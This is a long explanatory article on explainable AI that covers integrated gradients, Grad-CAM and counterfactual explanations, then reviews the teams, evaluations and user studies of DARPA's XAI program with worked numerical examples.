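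Sundararajan, Taly and Yan defended integrated gradients mainly with axioms, because they found that tests on data could not separate a bad explanation from a badly behaved model. They also argued that it was the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) reported that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and supplied new sets of axioms that single out the method.

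The method found both sensible and odd patterns. For a network that grades eye disease in diabetics from photos of the retina, it highlighted a few pixels that seemed to be lesions. For a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, it revealed an unwanted effect: the name "charles" pushed a question toward the "yes or no" category.

The baseline matters as much as it does for SHAP. The formula multiplies by $x_i-x'_i$, so with a black baseline every black pixel gets an attribution of zero, even if the network recognized a black cat by its fur. The paper also acknowledges that it does not address interactions between features or the logic that a network uses.

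### Grad-CAM: find the region

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) used gradients differently, to find the region of a photo that supports a particular label. It needs a convolutional network, the usual type for images at the time, so the loan example cannot illustrate it. Such a network produces feature maps, which are coarse grids laid over the photo. Each map corresponds to one learned pattern, and the number in each cell measures how strongly that pattern appears there.

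A user picks a label $c$, such as "tiger cat", which has a score $y^c$. The program computes how much this score would change with each cell of each map $A^k$ in a late layer of the network, and averages the result over the $Z$ cells of the map. This gives one weight per map. It then adds up the maps, multiplied by their weights, and sets negative totals to zero (the step called ReLU):

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

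Suppose there are two maps, one for stripes with a weight of 0.5 and one for floppy ears with a weight of −0.4. A cell with stripes at strength 2 and floppy ears at strength 1 gets 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 and lights up on the heat map. A cell with no stripes and floppy ears at strength 3 gets −1.2, which becomes zero. The weights would be different for the label "boxer", a dog breed, and the second cell might light up. Several earlier saliency methods produced nearly the same picture for both labels.

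Grad-CAM's heat maps lack fine detail. For two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had only 14 by 14 cells. The heat map can show that the network used the region with the cat, but not whether the stripes led it to predict "tiger cat" rather than another kind of cat. Selvaraju and colleagues combined Grad-CAM with a sharper gradient method to recover some of the detail.

Grad-CAM's developers compared its maps with a slower test, covering one patch of a photo at a time and measuring how much the model's score changed. Across 2,510 images, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings. The other methods they tried did worse, at 0.17 to 0.22. Still, 0.25 is not a close match, and the comparison assumes that covering patches is a good standard.

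Knowing which parts of an image influenced a network can still be enough to reveal a problem. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 photos of each from an image search. It was 82 percent accurate on a new test set, but heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training photos, 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the classes the same size, accuracy rose to 90 percent.

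Grad-CAM remains common in medical imaging. *Enhancing SHAP Explainability for Diagnostic and Prognostic ML Models in Alzheimer Disease* (2026) reports that Alzheimer's researchers use SHAP and LIME mainly for tables of patient data and Grad-CAM for brain scans. Some researchers apply several methods to the same images, as in the malaria study *Towards Transparent Diagnostics* (2026), which uses Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP.

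### Counterfactual explanations: the smallest change that would matter

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change in the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter and colleagues proposed the method partly for legal reasons, since a company can give such an explanation without disclosing how its model works.

The applicant with 70 points has high income and high debt, and the bank refused her because she scored below 80. Of the three other combinations in the table, only high income with low debt scores at least 80. Her counterfactual explanation is: "With the same income and low debt, your score would have been 90, and the bank would have approved the loan."

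Real models have too many possible inputs for anyone to look through them all, so Wachter and colleagues treated the task as an optimization problem:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the original applicant, $x'$ is the altered version the program searches for, and $y'$ is the desired score. The first part is small when the altered applicant's score is close to $y'$, and the second, $d$, is small when little about her has changed. The program adjusts the applicant's data while keeping the model's weights fixed, the reverse of what happens in training.

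$\lambda$ sets how much the score counts relative to the distance. The program starts with a low value and raises it until the score is close enough to the target. For example, suppose the applicant's debt can range from 0 (high) to 1 (low), her income stays the same, and the target score is 80. If $d$ is the distance her debt moves, a $\lambda$ of 0.01 gives a debt level of 0.375 and a score of 77.5, because the distance still counts heavily. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.1 gives a level of about 0.49 and a score of 79.75. As $\lambda$ rises further, the level approaches 0.5, so she needs to move halfway from high to low debt on this scale.

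The distance function decides which changes count as small. Wachter and colleagues suggested

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of feature $k$ from its middle value. If incomes typically differ from the middle by 10,000 pounds and debts by 5,000, then a change of 10,000 pounds in debt counts as twice as large as the same change in income. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce answers that change only one or two features, which people can read easily.

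They tested this on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. For each student, they searched for changes that would lead to an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the search proposed impossible values, such as earlier grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. With the distance they suggested and race restricted to its two recorded values, the search changed only the exam score for the white students in the example. For the two black students, it also changed their race to white.

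That is direct evidence that the model's prediction for those two students depended on race. The white students' explanations leave race out, but race may still have affected their predictions, because a counterfactual covers only some of the facts a decision depends on. According to the paper, judging a model's fairness takes statistics on many people, like those ProPublica had collected on COMPAS.

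Several changes may work equally well. If the bank lowered its cutoff to 55, the 50-point applicant could get a loan by raising his income or reducing his debt. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommended giving people several different counterfactuals, especially because the nearest one may involve something they can't change, such as their age.

Counterfactual explanations also don't account for cause and effect in the real world. An applicant who takes a better-paid job raises her income but may reset her years with the same employer, so a model that uses both might still refuse her. The advice becomes unreliable if the bank replaces its model, unless the bank promises to honor the old terms. For photos, the smallest change that flips a label is often invisible to people, so it explains nothing to them. Researchers had already been computing such changes, called adversarial perturbations,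 to fool networks.

### Why 70 points, and how to get to 80

Attributions and counterfactuals can give the 70-point applicant completely different explanations. With the 50-point applicant as the baseline, her Shapley values are 20 for income and 0 for debt, because the two applicants have the same debt. These values correctly explain why she has 70 points instead of 50. But if the bank sent them to her as the reason for her refusal, it would be citing the income that counted in her favor and leaving out the debt that kept her below the approval threshold. The counterfactual involves only her debt.

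Using the 90-point applicant, who got the loan, as the baseline gives her values of 0 for income and −20 for debt, so the attribution now also correctly points to debt. A bank that uses attributions to explain refusals should probably compare each refused applicant with an approved one.

This does not solve the problem when more than one feature differs. Compared with the 90-point applicant, the 50-point applicant gets −25 for income and −15 for debt. He might conclude that a high income alone would raise his score to 75, when it would raise it only to 70. He might also conclude that he only needs to raise his income, when neither change is enough without the other. The counterfactual shows that he needs to change both, but not which one lowers his score more.

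Wachter and colleagues called the two approaches "generally incomparable". In their one-input example, a person wants to bring the score down to −10. One of the fitted lines gives an input of −2.5, where the real score is 91.5. The counterfactual gives an input of 2.15, where the real score is −10. But they added that the counterfactual would not help someone who wanted to know how the score changes near the current input.

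## What did DARPA's teams build, and how did the plan change?

Gunning and Aha reported that, of the 11 developer teams that began work in May 2017, five worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomy, and three on both. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) led the psychology team. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, Clancey lists Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and Shane Mueller as his colleagues there.

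The developers gave users very different kinds of explanations. The four projects below produced a ranked list of causes, names for neurons, a few example photos, and a sentence.

### Charles River Analytics: switch concepts off

Charles River Analytics, a company in Massachusetts, called its system CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning). Anyone with access to a neural network can switch off a unit and see what changes. But an analyst learns nothing from hearing that a particular neuron caused the network to detect a pedestrian. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, ran such experiments on larger patterns that a person might recognize, such as a head:

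1. They attached small extra networks, called autoencoders, at three or four depths of an image classifier. An autoencoder compresses the activity at its depth into a few maps over the photo and then reconstructs the activity from them. Training pushed the maps to be simple while keeping the classifier's output nearly the same.
2. They switched off each map at random, one time in ten, and recorded the effects on later maps and on the output.
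3. They fitted a causal Bayesian network to these records. This is a diagram of arrows from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each effect.
4. They ranked the maps by how much they influenced the output.

The effect of a map $x_i$ on an output $x_j$, given the evidence $Z$ about a photo, is

$$\mathrm{Effect}(x_i\to x_j,Z)=P(x_j\mid do(x_i),Z)-P(x_j\mid Z)$$

where $do(x_i)$ means that the experimenter forces the map to a value instead of just observing it, and $Z$ leaves out anything that the map itself influences. The ranking uses the average over the map's possible values.

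For a pedestrian detector, the map with the largest average effect scored 0.175. A map that seemed to pick out a person's outline scored 0.097, and one that seemed to pick out feet scored 0.0007, so hiding someone's feet would probably make little difference to the detector.

The researchers chose the words "outline" and "feet" by looking at the photos with the most similar maps and deciding what they had in common. A label can therefore be wrong even when the measured effect is right.

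The team then tried causal explanations on a software agent that had learned to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) recalled that the agent played well and seemed to dodge down side streets at the last moment. They wanted explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy, and would have kept going if the enemy had not been there", but none of the explanations their program produced made sense.

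When a lot of debugging did not fix the explanations, the researchers began to suspect the agent rather than the explanation program. They removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player elsewhere, and each change made the agent's score collapse. The agent had earned its high scores by memorizing good moves for the situations it usually met. It had no general rule for avoiding enemies, so there was no such reason for an explanation to report.

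Other learning algorithms had the same weakness to varying degrees. In CoinRun, a game designed to provide many variants of the same task, the algorithm used for Amidar handled 80 percent of new variants after training on 10,000, and another algorithm handled 90 percent.

For its final system, the team moved to the strategy game StarCraft II. The player defended a base with two groups of five marines and could hand one group over to an AI. An earlier version had been too complicated to explain to a non-expert in each participant's hour or so. This time the researchers deliberately made the AI fail in specific situations, for example when an enemy was in the bottom left and the number of marines was odd, so they knew what a correct explanation should contain. But a rule like this is much easier to explain than the Amidar agent's behavior, so success here is weaker evidence about AI systems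 whose faults were not deliberate.

Druce and colleagues also had more counterfactuals than they could use, because many different changes would have altered the AI's choice. They illustrated the problem with an old puzzle about flowers that died because nobody watered them. The Queen of England could have saved them just as the gardener could, but only the gardener's failure sounds like an explanation. The researchers found no general way to automate that judgment.

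### Raytheon BBN and MIT: name the neurons

The defense contractor Raytheon BBN worked with MIT, Georgia Tech and the University of Texas at Austin on software that answers typed questions about photos. One of its main components was a technique that MIT researchers had published a month before the program started. The technique, described in *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), tests whether single units in an image network respond to things people have words for. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), credits funding from Raytheon BBN's DARPA contract.

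The researchers assembled a large collection of photos in which people had marked the pixels that show a lamp, a wheel, the color red, and so on, for more than a thousand concepts. They ran every photo through the network and, for each unit, kept only the places where its activity was in the top 0.5 percent. They then compared those places with the marked pixels:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum|M_k\cap L_c|}{\sum|M_k\cup L_c|}$$

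$M_k$ is the area where unit $k$ is most active, $L_c$ is the area marked as concept $c$, and the sums run over the photos. The score is the overlap divided by the total area that either covers. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the score is above 0.04, and it gets the name of the concept it scores highest on.

That threshold is lenient. If a unit is most active on 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500, and 200 are in both, the score is 200/2,300, or about 0.09. The unit then counts as a "lamp" detector even though four-fifths of its most active pixels show something else. Bau and colleagues found that moving the threshold did not change how networks ranked against each other, but a user reading an explanation of one answer needs each unit's label to be right.

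To check the names, the researchers showed online workers the image patches that activated each unit most. In the last layer tested, the workers accepted 71 percent of the automatic names and 91 percent of the names people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37 percent and 82 percent. These percentages cover only units for which workers had already agreed with a human-written name.

Another of their experiments is relevant to DARPA's chart of accuracy against explainability. They mathematically mixed the units of one layer together in a way that the rest of the network could undo exactly. This left accuracy unchanged but reduced the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit by 80 percent. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate even if one is much easier to interpret.

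The Raytheon BBN system, EQUAS, turned the names into sentences such as "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". It also offered heat maps, similar cases from the training data, and reasons for rejecting other answers. In *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium* (2021), Ferguson, Batra and colleagues reported that such fixed explanations had only limited positive effects. DARPA had told bidders that a dialog was optional, but this team came to think explanations become much more useful when people can edit them and the system acts on the edits.

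The MIT members showed how editing might work on a network that generates pictures. A user marks an example of what should change, and the software alters one layer's weights to match. In one case, the edited network drew trees growing from the tops of all its towers, without any training on new photos. The team's attempts to let users correct an aircraft detector in a similar way were still at an early stage when the XAI program ended.

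### Rutgers: choose the examples

People expect an image classifier to label a picture as they would. Yang, Vong and colleagues, at Rutgers and two other universities, addressed this habit in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021). One of their examples is a photo of a barn that a network had labeled "flagpole". Someone asked to guess the network's label would naturally say "barn", so their system searches the training data for two photos of barns and two of flagpoles that would lead the person to guess "flagpole" instead.

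It does this by simulating a learner. The program gives the learner a set of examples, asks it to label the barn photo, and favors sets that lead it to the network's answer:

$$P_T(\{\tau\}\mid y^*,d^*)\propto f_L(y^*\mid d^*,\{\tau\})$$

Here $d^*$ is the photo, $y^*$ is the label the network gave it, $\{\tau\}$ is a set of examples, and $f_L$ is the probability that the simulated learner gives the same label after seeing them. Suppose the network's label is "flagpole" and there are only four candidate sets, which lead the learner to give that label with probabilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. These add up to 2, so the chance of choosing the best set is 0.9/2, or 45 percent, and the chance of choosing the worst is 10 percent.

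The same calculation can produce a saliency map if the program treats each pixel as a tiny example. The map shows which pixels are most likely to lead the learner to the network's label. Yang and colleagues noted that this method is mathematically equivalent to RISE, an existing saliency method.

The method depends on the simulated learner resembling a person. Yang and colleagues built theirs from the network they were explaining, replacing only its last layer, because they argued that this kind of network matches human labels well. When they tested the examples on people, the people became modestly better at guessing the network's labels. However, the examples are chosen because they lead to the right guess, whether or not they reflect what led the network to a label such as "flagpole", so a person could learn to predict the label and still be wrong about the reason for it.

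### UC Berkeley: explain the driving

DARPA's woodpecker example had a similar gap, since the network that wrote the explanation might not have had information about what the classifier had used. A team led by the University of California, Berkeley tried to close this gap for self-driving cars. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) distinguished introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal state, from rationalizations, which justify its behavior afterward.

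They trained one network, the controller, to predict a car's acceleration and change of course from dashcam video. It divides each frame into regions and gives each region an attention weight. The weights add up to 1, and a region with no weight cannot affect the output. A second network writes a sentence such as "the car slows down because the light is red". The researchers compared three ways of connecting the two:

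- With strong alignment, the writer receives the image regions as the controller weighted them.
- With weak alignment, the writer chooses its own weights but pays a penalty in training for departing from the controller's.
- For a rationalization, the writer chooses its own weights freely, though it still knows what the car did.

The penalty for weak alignment is

$$\mathcal{L}_a=\lambda_a\sum_t\sum_i\alpha^c_{t,i}\bigl(\log\alpha^c_{t,i}-\log\alpha^j_{t,i}\bigr)$$

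where $\alpha^c_{t,i}$ and $\alpha^j_{t,i}$ are the weights that the controller and the writer give to region $i$ at time $t$, and $\lambda_a$ sets how much the penalty counts. Suppose the controller gives 0.8 to a traffic light and 0.2 to a parked van. If the writer splits its attention equally, the inner sum is about 0.19. If it gives 0.2 to the light and 0.8 to the van, the sum is about 0.83.

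To train the model that wrote the explanations, the researchers paid online workers who knew US driving rules to watch dashcam clips and describe, as a driving instructor would, what the driver did and why. The dataset, BDD-X, has 6,984 clips with over 26,000 described actions. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that the workers' reasons are rationalizations by onlookers, and that nobody can collect the controller's true reasons. They judged the model's sentences by how well they matched the workers' reasons, and alignment generally improved the match.

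Alignment only restricts which parts of the image the text generator uses, though. If a red light and another car's brake lights fall in the same region, the sentence may mention the red light when the controller responded to the car.

The dataset is still in use. *X-Blocks* (2026) analyzes 16,392 of its explanations and calls it a benchmark for explainable automated vehicles.

### The other seven teams

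The table follows the descriptions by Gunning and Aha, who wrote partway through the program.

| Team | How it tried to explain a system | Where it tried this |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA | A diagram of how the system combined what it saw, which users could question in a dialog | Video from camera networks, robots in virtual reality, simulated driving |
| Oregon State | An extra network that reduces a decision to a few features, which experts then name | Strategy games |
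| PARC | A layer of human concepts between a drone's networks and its operator, plus maps that divide a flight into explained segments | Simulated drones |
| Carnegie Mellon | Agents whose plans people can inspect, and tools that trace an action back to the training data behind it | Atari games, simulated driving, service robots |
| SRI International | Written reasons shown next to the visual evidence for an answer | Questions about images and films |
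| University of Texas at Dallas | Structured probability models that users can explore and correct | Activities in cooking videos and biology labs |
| Texas A&M | Simple models trained to imitate deep networks | News, social media and images |

### What happened to the common tests

In the second phase, every team was supposed to work on common problems set by the evaluator. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program: A Retrospective* (*Applied AI Letters*, 2021), the program's managers and evaluator, Gunning, Vorm, Wang and Turek, wrote that it soon became clear that exploring many approaches across many kinds of problems would be more valuable. Three rounds of evaluation still took place, one in the first phase and two in the second.

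The change was understandable, because a test that suits a drone operator does not suit someone searching cooking videos. But without shared test problems, future developers had no direct comparison to help them choose a technique. Nobody could say, for example, whether an analyst would do better with Rutgers's examples or Raytheon BBN's heat maps.

For the final year, a group led by Eric Vorm of the Naval Research Laboratory, the program's evaluator, developed an explanation scoring system. The system rates the design of a user study, not the explanation being tested. It covers the task, the subject area, the explanations and their interface, the participants, the hypothesis, the data collection and the analysis. A careful study could therefore score well even if it found no benefit.

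This was probably a useful correction for computer scientists with little experience running experiments on people. Mueller and colleagues had recommended in their literature review that AI researchers report their participants, instructions and control conditions as fully as experimental psychologists do. A score for rigor helps a reader judge how far to trust each team's finding, but it cannot replace a comparison of results because it doesn't show which technique to use.

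### From explanation to trust or mistrust

DARPA wanted the psychology team to check its computational model's predictions against the developers' results. A reliable model could have let developers discard weak explanations before recruiting people to test them. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues wrote that developing such models "proved to be a bridge too far". Instead, the team produced descriptive models that lay out the steps and how to measure them but do not predict the size of any effect.

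In IHMC's main model, a user receives an explanation, which revises her mental model of the system. A better mental model improves how well she and the system perform the task together. She may trust or mistrust the system at first, and either can give way to appropriate trust as her understanding improves. Appropriate trust then leads to appropriate use.

In the truck video example, the system flags a clip and explains that it recognized the shape of a truck. The analyst expects it to flag buses too, since their shape is similar, and becomes suspicious of it. After looking at more clips, she finds that it confuses the two only at night, so she relies on it for daytime clips and checks its results for nighttime ones. Her early mistrust was a normal step in learning when to rely on the system, but a questionnaire given right after the first explanation would have recorded it as a failure.

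Each stage of the model has its own test. Researchers can check explanations against set criteria for quality, ask users whether the explanations satisfy them, test whether users understand the system, and measure how well they do the task. If the analyst likes the explanations but cannot predict the system any better, the problem lies in the step from explanation to mental model. IHMC also held that users need to explore a system's behavior for themselves, especially borderline cases and the ways people can fool neural networks.

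Gunning and Aha changed DARPA's original five measures in the version they published with the model. They added the goodness of the explanation and the accuracy of the underlying AI model, and dropped the user's ability to correct errors. They still included no separate test of faithfulness. The accuracy of an explanation appears by name only as something users rate when asked how satisfied they are.

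### Two assumptions that weakened, and a toolkit

The original plan focused on one kind of user, the domain expert. By 2021, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues had concluded that no universal solution existed, because different users need different explanations. A doctor explains a diagnosis differently to another doctor, a patient and a review board. Gunning and his colleagues considered automatically adapting explanations to such a range of people well beyond the state of the art.

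They also reported evidence against a strict conflict between accuracy and explainability, since training a system to explain itself can give it extra information to learn from. Ferguson and colleagues, for example, collected people's judgments about which parts of a photo mattered for answering a question and trained a network to rely on the same parts. On a test designed to catch systems that guess from the wording of the question, the network scored 46.7 percent, compared with 41.2 percent for earlier approaches built on the same base network. But the new network also had human guidance for 6 percent of its training images, so the comparison does not show that explainability itself produced the gain. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues cautioned that the benefit may not hold in all cases.

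At the end, the program delivered a toolkit called XAITK, a public website that gathers the teams' code, papers, reports and lessons. It is a collection of research products more than a single package that a developer could install and run. It is uncertain whether anyone maintains the whole collection in 2026. Code like this tends to stop working as the software it depends on changes, so each item needs regular updates.

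Matt Turek, who took over the XAI program from Gunning in 2019, later managed In the Moment, a DARPA program announced in 2022. It concerns decisions on which trusted experts may disagree, such as whom to treat first after a mass-casualty attack, and aims to measure how closely an algorithm's choices match those of the experts.

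## What did the program's user studies find?

About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through an experiment, in person or over a video call, while the other 10,800 worked alone, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from 2021, gave these figures along with six lessons:

- Users prefer AI systems that explain their decisions to systems that only give decisions.
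- Explanations improve users' performance only if the task is difficult enough for an explanation to help.
- Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and they are particularly valuable for unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting explanations can lower performance.
- Measurements can change over time.
- Letting users give a system advice raises their trust significantly more than explanations alone.

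Turek gave no measurements for these lessons. The only source he listed with them is a May 2019 report on the first of the program's three rounds of evaluation, so it is unclear how many of the 12,700 people each lesson is based on. The teams' own papers are more specific and support some of the lessons fairly well, but several teams ran experiments that could not show whether the explanations helped.

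### Heat maps, reward bars, or both

Oregon State ran the cleanest of these experiments. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues built a small strategy game in which a program controls a tank in the middle of a map and must attack something in one of four quadrants. The tank gains points for damaging enemies and loses them for damage to itself or its friends. The small game let the researchers show every participant the same 14 decisions, whereas people watching a full-size strategy game notice different ones.

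The program estimates how many future points each possible attack will bring, separately for six types of reward, such as "enemy fort destroyed" or "friendly fort damaged". It then adds up the estimates and picks the attack with the highest total:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c}Q_c(s,a)$$

Here $Q_c(s,a)$ is the number of points of type $c$ that the program predicts it will get after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Suppose it predicts +100 and −30 from attacking a fort, and +40 and −5 from attacking a tank. A user who sees only the totals, 70 and 35, learns that the program will attack the fort. Reward bars show all four numbers, so the user also learns that the program is trading more damage to its friends for a bigger gain. The bars are faithful because the program chooses by adding up these numbers.

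The other explanation was a set of saliency maps. The researchers made them by changing one property of an object, such as its health, and recording how much the estimates changed.

They recruited 124 people at their university, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Of these, 97 had played strategy games for at least ten hours. One group saw the maps, one saw the bars, one saw both, and one saw neither. At each decision, participants predicted what the program would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, participants described in writing how the program makes decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of its actual principles.

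The group with both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with neither (p = 0.005; chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about once in 200 experiments). Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement. Participants who saw the bars, with or without the maps, did clearly better than everyone else (p = 0.012). The evidence from the same comparison for the maps was weaker (p = 0.086). The researchers assigned explanations to whole lab sessions but analyzed participants as individuals, so these figures may somewhat overstate the certainty.

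Participants also learned different things from the two explanations. One flaw in the program was that it predicted penalties for attacking friendly units, even though it avoided such attacks whenever it had another option. It had learned to predict these penalties during training, when it sometimes acted at random. Only eight people noticed the flaw, and all of them had seen the reward bars. The evidence for the maps is weaker. Fifteen people noticed that the program behaved differently when it was close to destruction, and ten of them had seen the maps, but so had about half of all participants.

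The prediction results were much less encouraging, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. At four of them, at least 75 percent of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to improve the predictions. At two others, the AI attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than the 25 percent expected from guessing.

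At three more decisions, the people with both explanations did worst and those with neither did best. At one of these, one participant without explanations correctly guessed that the program would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while another with both tried to weigh several factors and got it wrong. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

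This is good evidence for Turek's lesson about mental effort. It also supports his lesson about difficulty, but a difficult task is not enough for explanations to help, since they also mostly failed on the decisions that people found hardest.

### A procedure for using explanations

The Oregon State team suspected that people had struggled to form a coherent picture of its earlier program because the program lacked a coherent model of the game. The team next built a program that plans ahead in a version of StarCraft II, described in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). It predicts what will happen after each possible move and searches the resulting tree of possibilities, which users can also look through.

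In one study, 11 students saw explanations with this tree, and another 11 used the same interface without the look-ahead. The researchers counted remarks about the program's reasoning that drew on an explanation. The students with the tree made 48, and the others made 20. This is a weak measure of understanding because it counts incorrect remarks too, and one category, "bug reports", included remarks that the explanation was confusing. A bigger diagram also gives people more to talk about.

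The team then noticed that participants spent much of their effort working out how to use the explanations. The researchers adapted the after-action review, which the US Army introduced in the 1970s to deal with a similar problem. In these reviews, soldiers go through a finished exercise with a fixed set of questions. In the adapted version, before each stretch of the game, users write down what they think should happen. Afterward they describe what happened, look at the explanation, say why the program acted as it did, and suggest what it should have done differently.

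To test the procedure, researchers asked experienced players to find flaws in the AI's reasoning. Everyone had the same explanations, but only some followed the procedure. Those who did reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 for the others (p < 0.0001).

More reports could just mean more guesses, so the researchers also measured recall, the share of the program's ten known flaws that a person found, and precision, the share of a person's reports that described real flaws. For example, someone whose 12 reports included 6 real flaws, each reported once, would have a recall of 60 percent and a precision of 50 percent. The players who followed the procedure did significantly better on both measures.

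This is strong evidence about the procedure but little evidence about the explanations, because both groups had them. Players who answered the same questions while watching replays without explanations might have found as many flaws. The researchers concluded that XAI should be a form of education, with learning goals and active exercises, and that simply handing explanations to users limits what the explanations can achieve.

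### Beliefs that explanations could not easily change

Charles River Analytics also found that people needed a lot of help with explanations. Its final study used the StarCraft II helper with the deliberate faults. The helper did badly in about a third of the waves of enemies, so a player who knew when it would fail could do better by using it only in the other waves. The participants had played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours. They played alone, then with the helper, and then with the helper after studying explanations of its behavior.

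Druce and colleagues reported that many participants had wrong ideas about the AI and held on to them. Some decided after a few failures that it was terrible and were reluctant to use it. Their experience with commercial games had led them to expect an AI that nearly always performs as intended.

Other participants understood a correct explanation but rejected it because they thought no human would fail for that reason. Their reaction is understandable, given rules such as the one about enemies in the bottom left and an odd number of marines. Many also described the AI as if it were a person, for example by calling it "scared of the big enemies".

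To change these beliefs, the researchers led each participant through a tutorial, contrasted clear examples of good and bad behavior, and had participants read explanations aloud and reflect on them several times. Afterward, participants understood the AI better, scored higher, and used it more selectively. Some also acted on the explanations during the game, placing their own marines where they would draw enemies out of the bottom left so that the AI would not fail.

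The researchers found no significant improvement without explanations, which makes practice less likely to be the main cause of the improvement with them. But participants got the explanations last, when they had the most experience, and with a good deal of coaching. In their account, Druce and colleagues do not give the number of participants, and they leave the full findings to another publication. The study supports the lesson that explanations are useful when an AI is wrong, at least for errors that follow a short rule. It does not show whether an analyst would benefit from the same explanations without an hour of guided instruction.

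### Eight people and an x-ray classifier

Rutgers tested its method of explaining by examples on medical trainees. For *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021), Folke, Yang and colleagues recruited seven radiology residents and a medical student. They worked with a neural network that detects pneumothorax on chest x-rays. In pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around a lung and can make the lung collapse. The network is right about 90 percent of the time, but the researchers chose x-rays so that it was wrong on half of them, which meant participants could not do well by assuming it was always right.

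In the first part, each participant diagnosed eight x-rays. For each one, they then saw four examples from the training data: a correct positive, a correct negative, a false alarm and a miss. They then saw the network's saliency map for that x-ray and predicted the network's diagnosis. On average, they predicted 6 of the 8 correctly, compared with 4 expected from guessing.

This result is less impressive than it sounds because the participants could almost read the diagnosis off the saliency map. The map shows the network's estimate of the probability that each pixel belongs to a pneumothorax, and the diagnosis depends on how many pixels have a high estimate.

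Turek cited the study as evidence that radiologists could predict the algorithm's output better than they could diagnose the condition. The comparison is unfair because they diagnosed the condition before seeing any map, and the network had misclassified half of the x-rays.

In the second part, participants learned the network's diagnosis for 16 more x-rays and decided whether to certify the network for similar images. They certified it in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right (72 percent) and in 25 of the 64 where it was wrong (39 percent). The researchers interpreted this as appropriate trust.

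The explanations may have had little to do with it. In 16 of the 25 mistaken certifications, the participant's reason was that they thought the network's answer was correct, so they had probably misread the x-ray themselves. The researchers asked six participants whether they agreed with the network, and agreement mostly determined their decisions. A radiologist can tell whether they agree with the network by reading the x-ray, without any explanation. Participants did not do reliably better with both the examples and the map than with the map alone. The researchers did not test anyone without explanations.

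A few comments suggest that the explanations did help. In some cases, participants thought the network's answer was right but declined to certify it because the network had looked in the wrong place or done badly on certain patients, such as those with earlier lung surgery. DARPA wanted users to make this kind of judgment, but the evidence comes from only a handful of cases.

### Advice to a self-driving car

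Turek's lesson about advice comes from the University of California, Berkeley. The team's earlier driving system only produced explanations. In their next project, *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules* (2020), Kim, Moon and colleagues trained a system with human advice, reasoning that people learn to drive by studying rules as well as by practicing. The system states what it observes and how it will respond, such as "I see a pedestrian crossing, so I stop", and then predicts how to control the car.

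According to Turek, advice in the form of written rules made the car safer and raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone. He did not report how large either gain was, how many people took part, or how the researchers measured trust. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues later described the approach more modestly in *Toward explainable and advisable model for self‐driving cars* (2021). Their system matched or outperformed earlier ones at generating explanations and at predicting a car's controls, though predicting the controls well does not necessarily mean avoiding accidents.

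More trust is an improvement only if the car drives well enough to justify it, and researchers on the Berkeley team had already defined a test of that. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) showed people two simulated driving programs of different quality. They counted trust as appropriate only if people rated the better program as more trustworthy and took control from it less often. Turek's slide doesn't include such a comparison for the advice study.

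### How far the lessons hold

The lesson that users prefer explanations is the hardest to connect to any of these experiments. It also matters least, because people can like an explanation, or rate it as satisfying, even if it does not help them.

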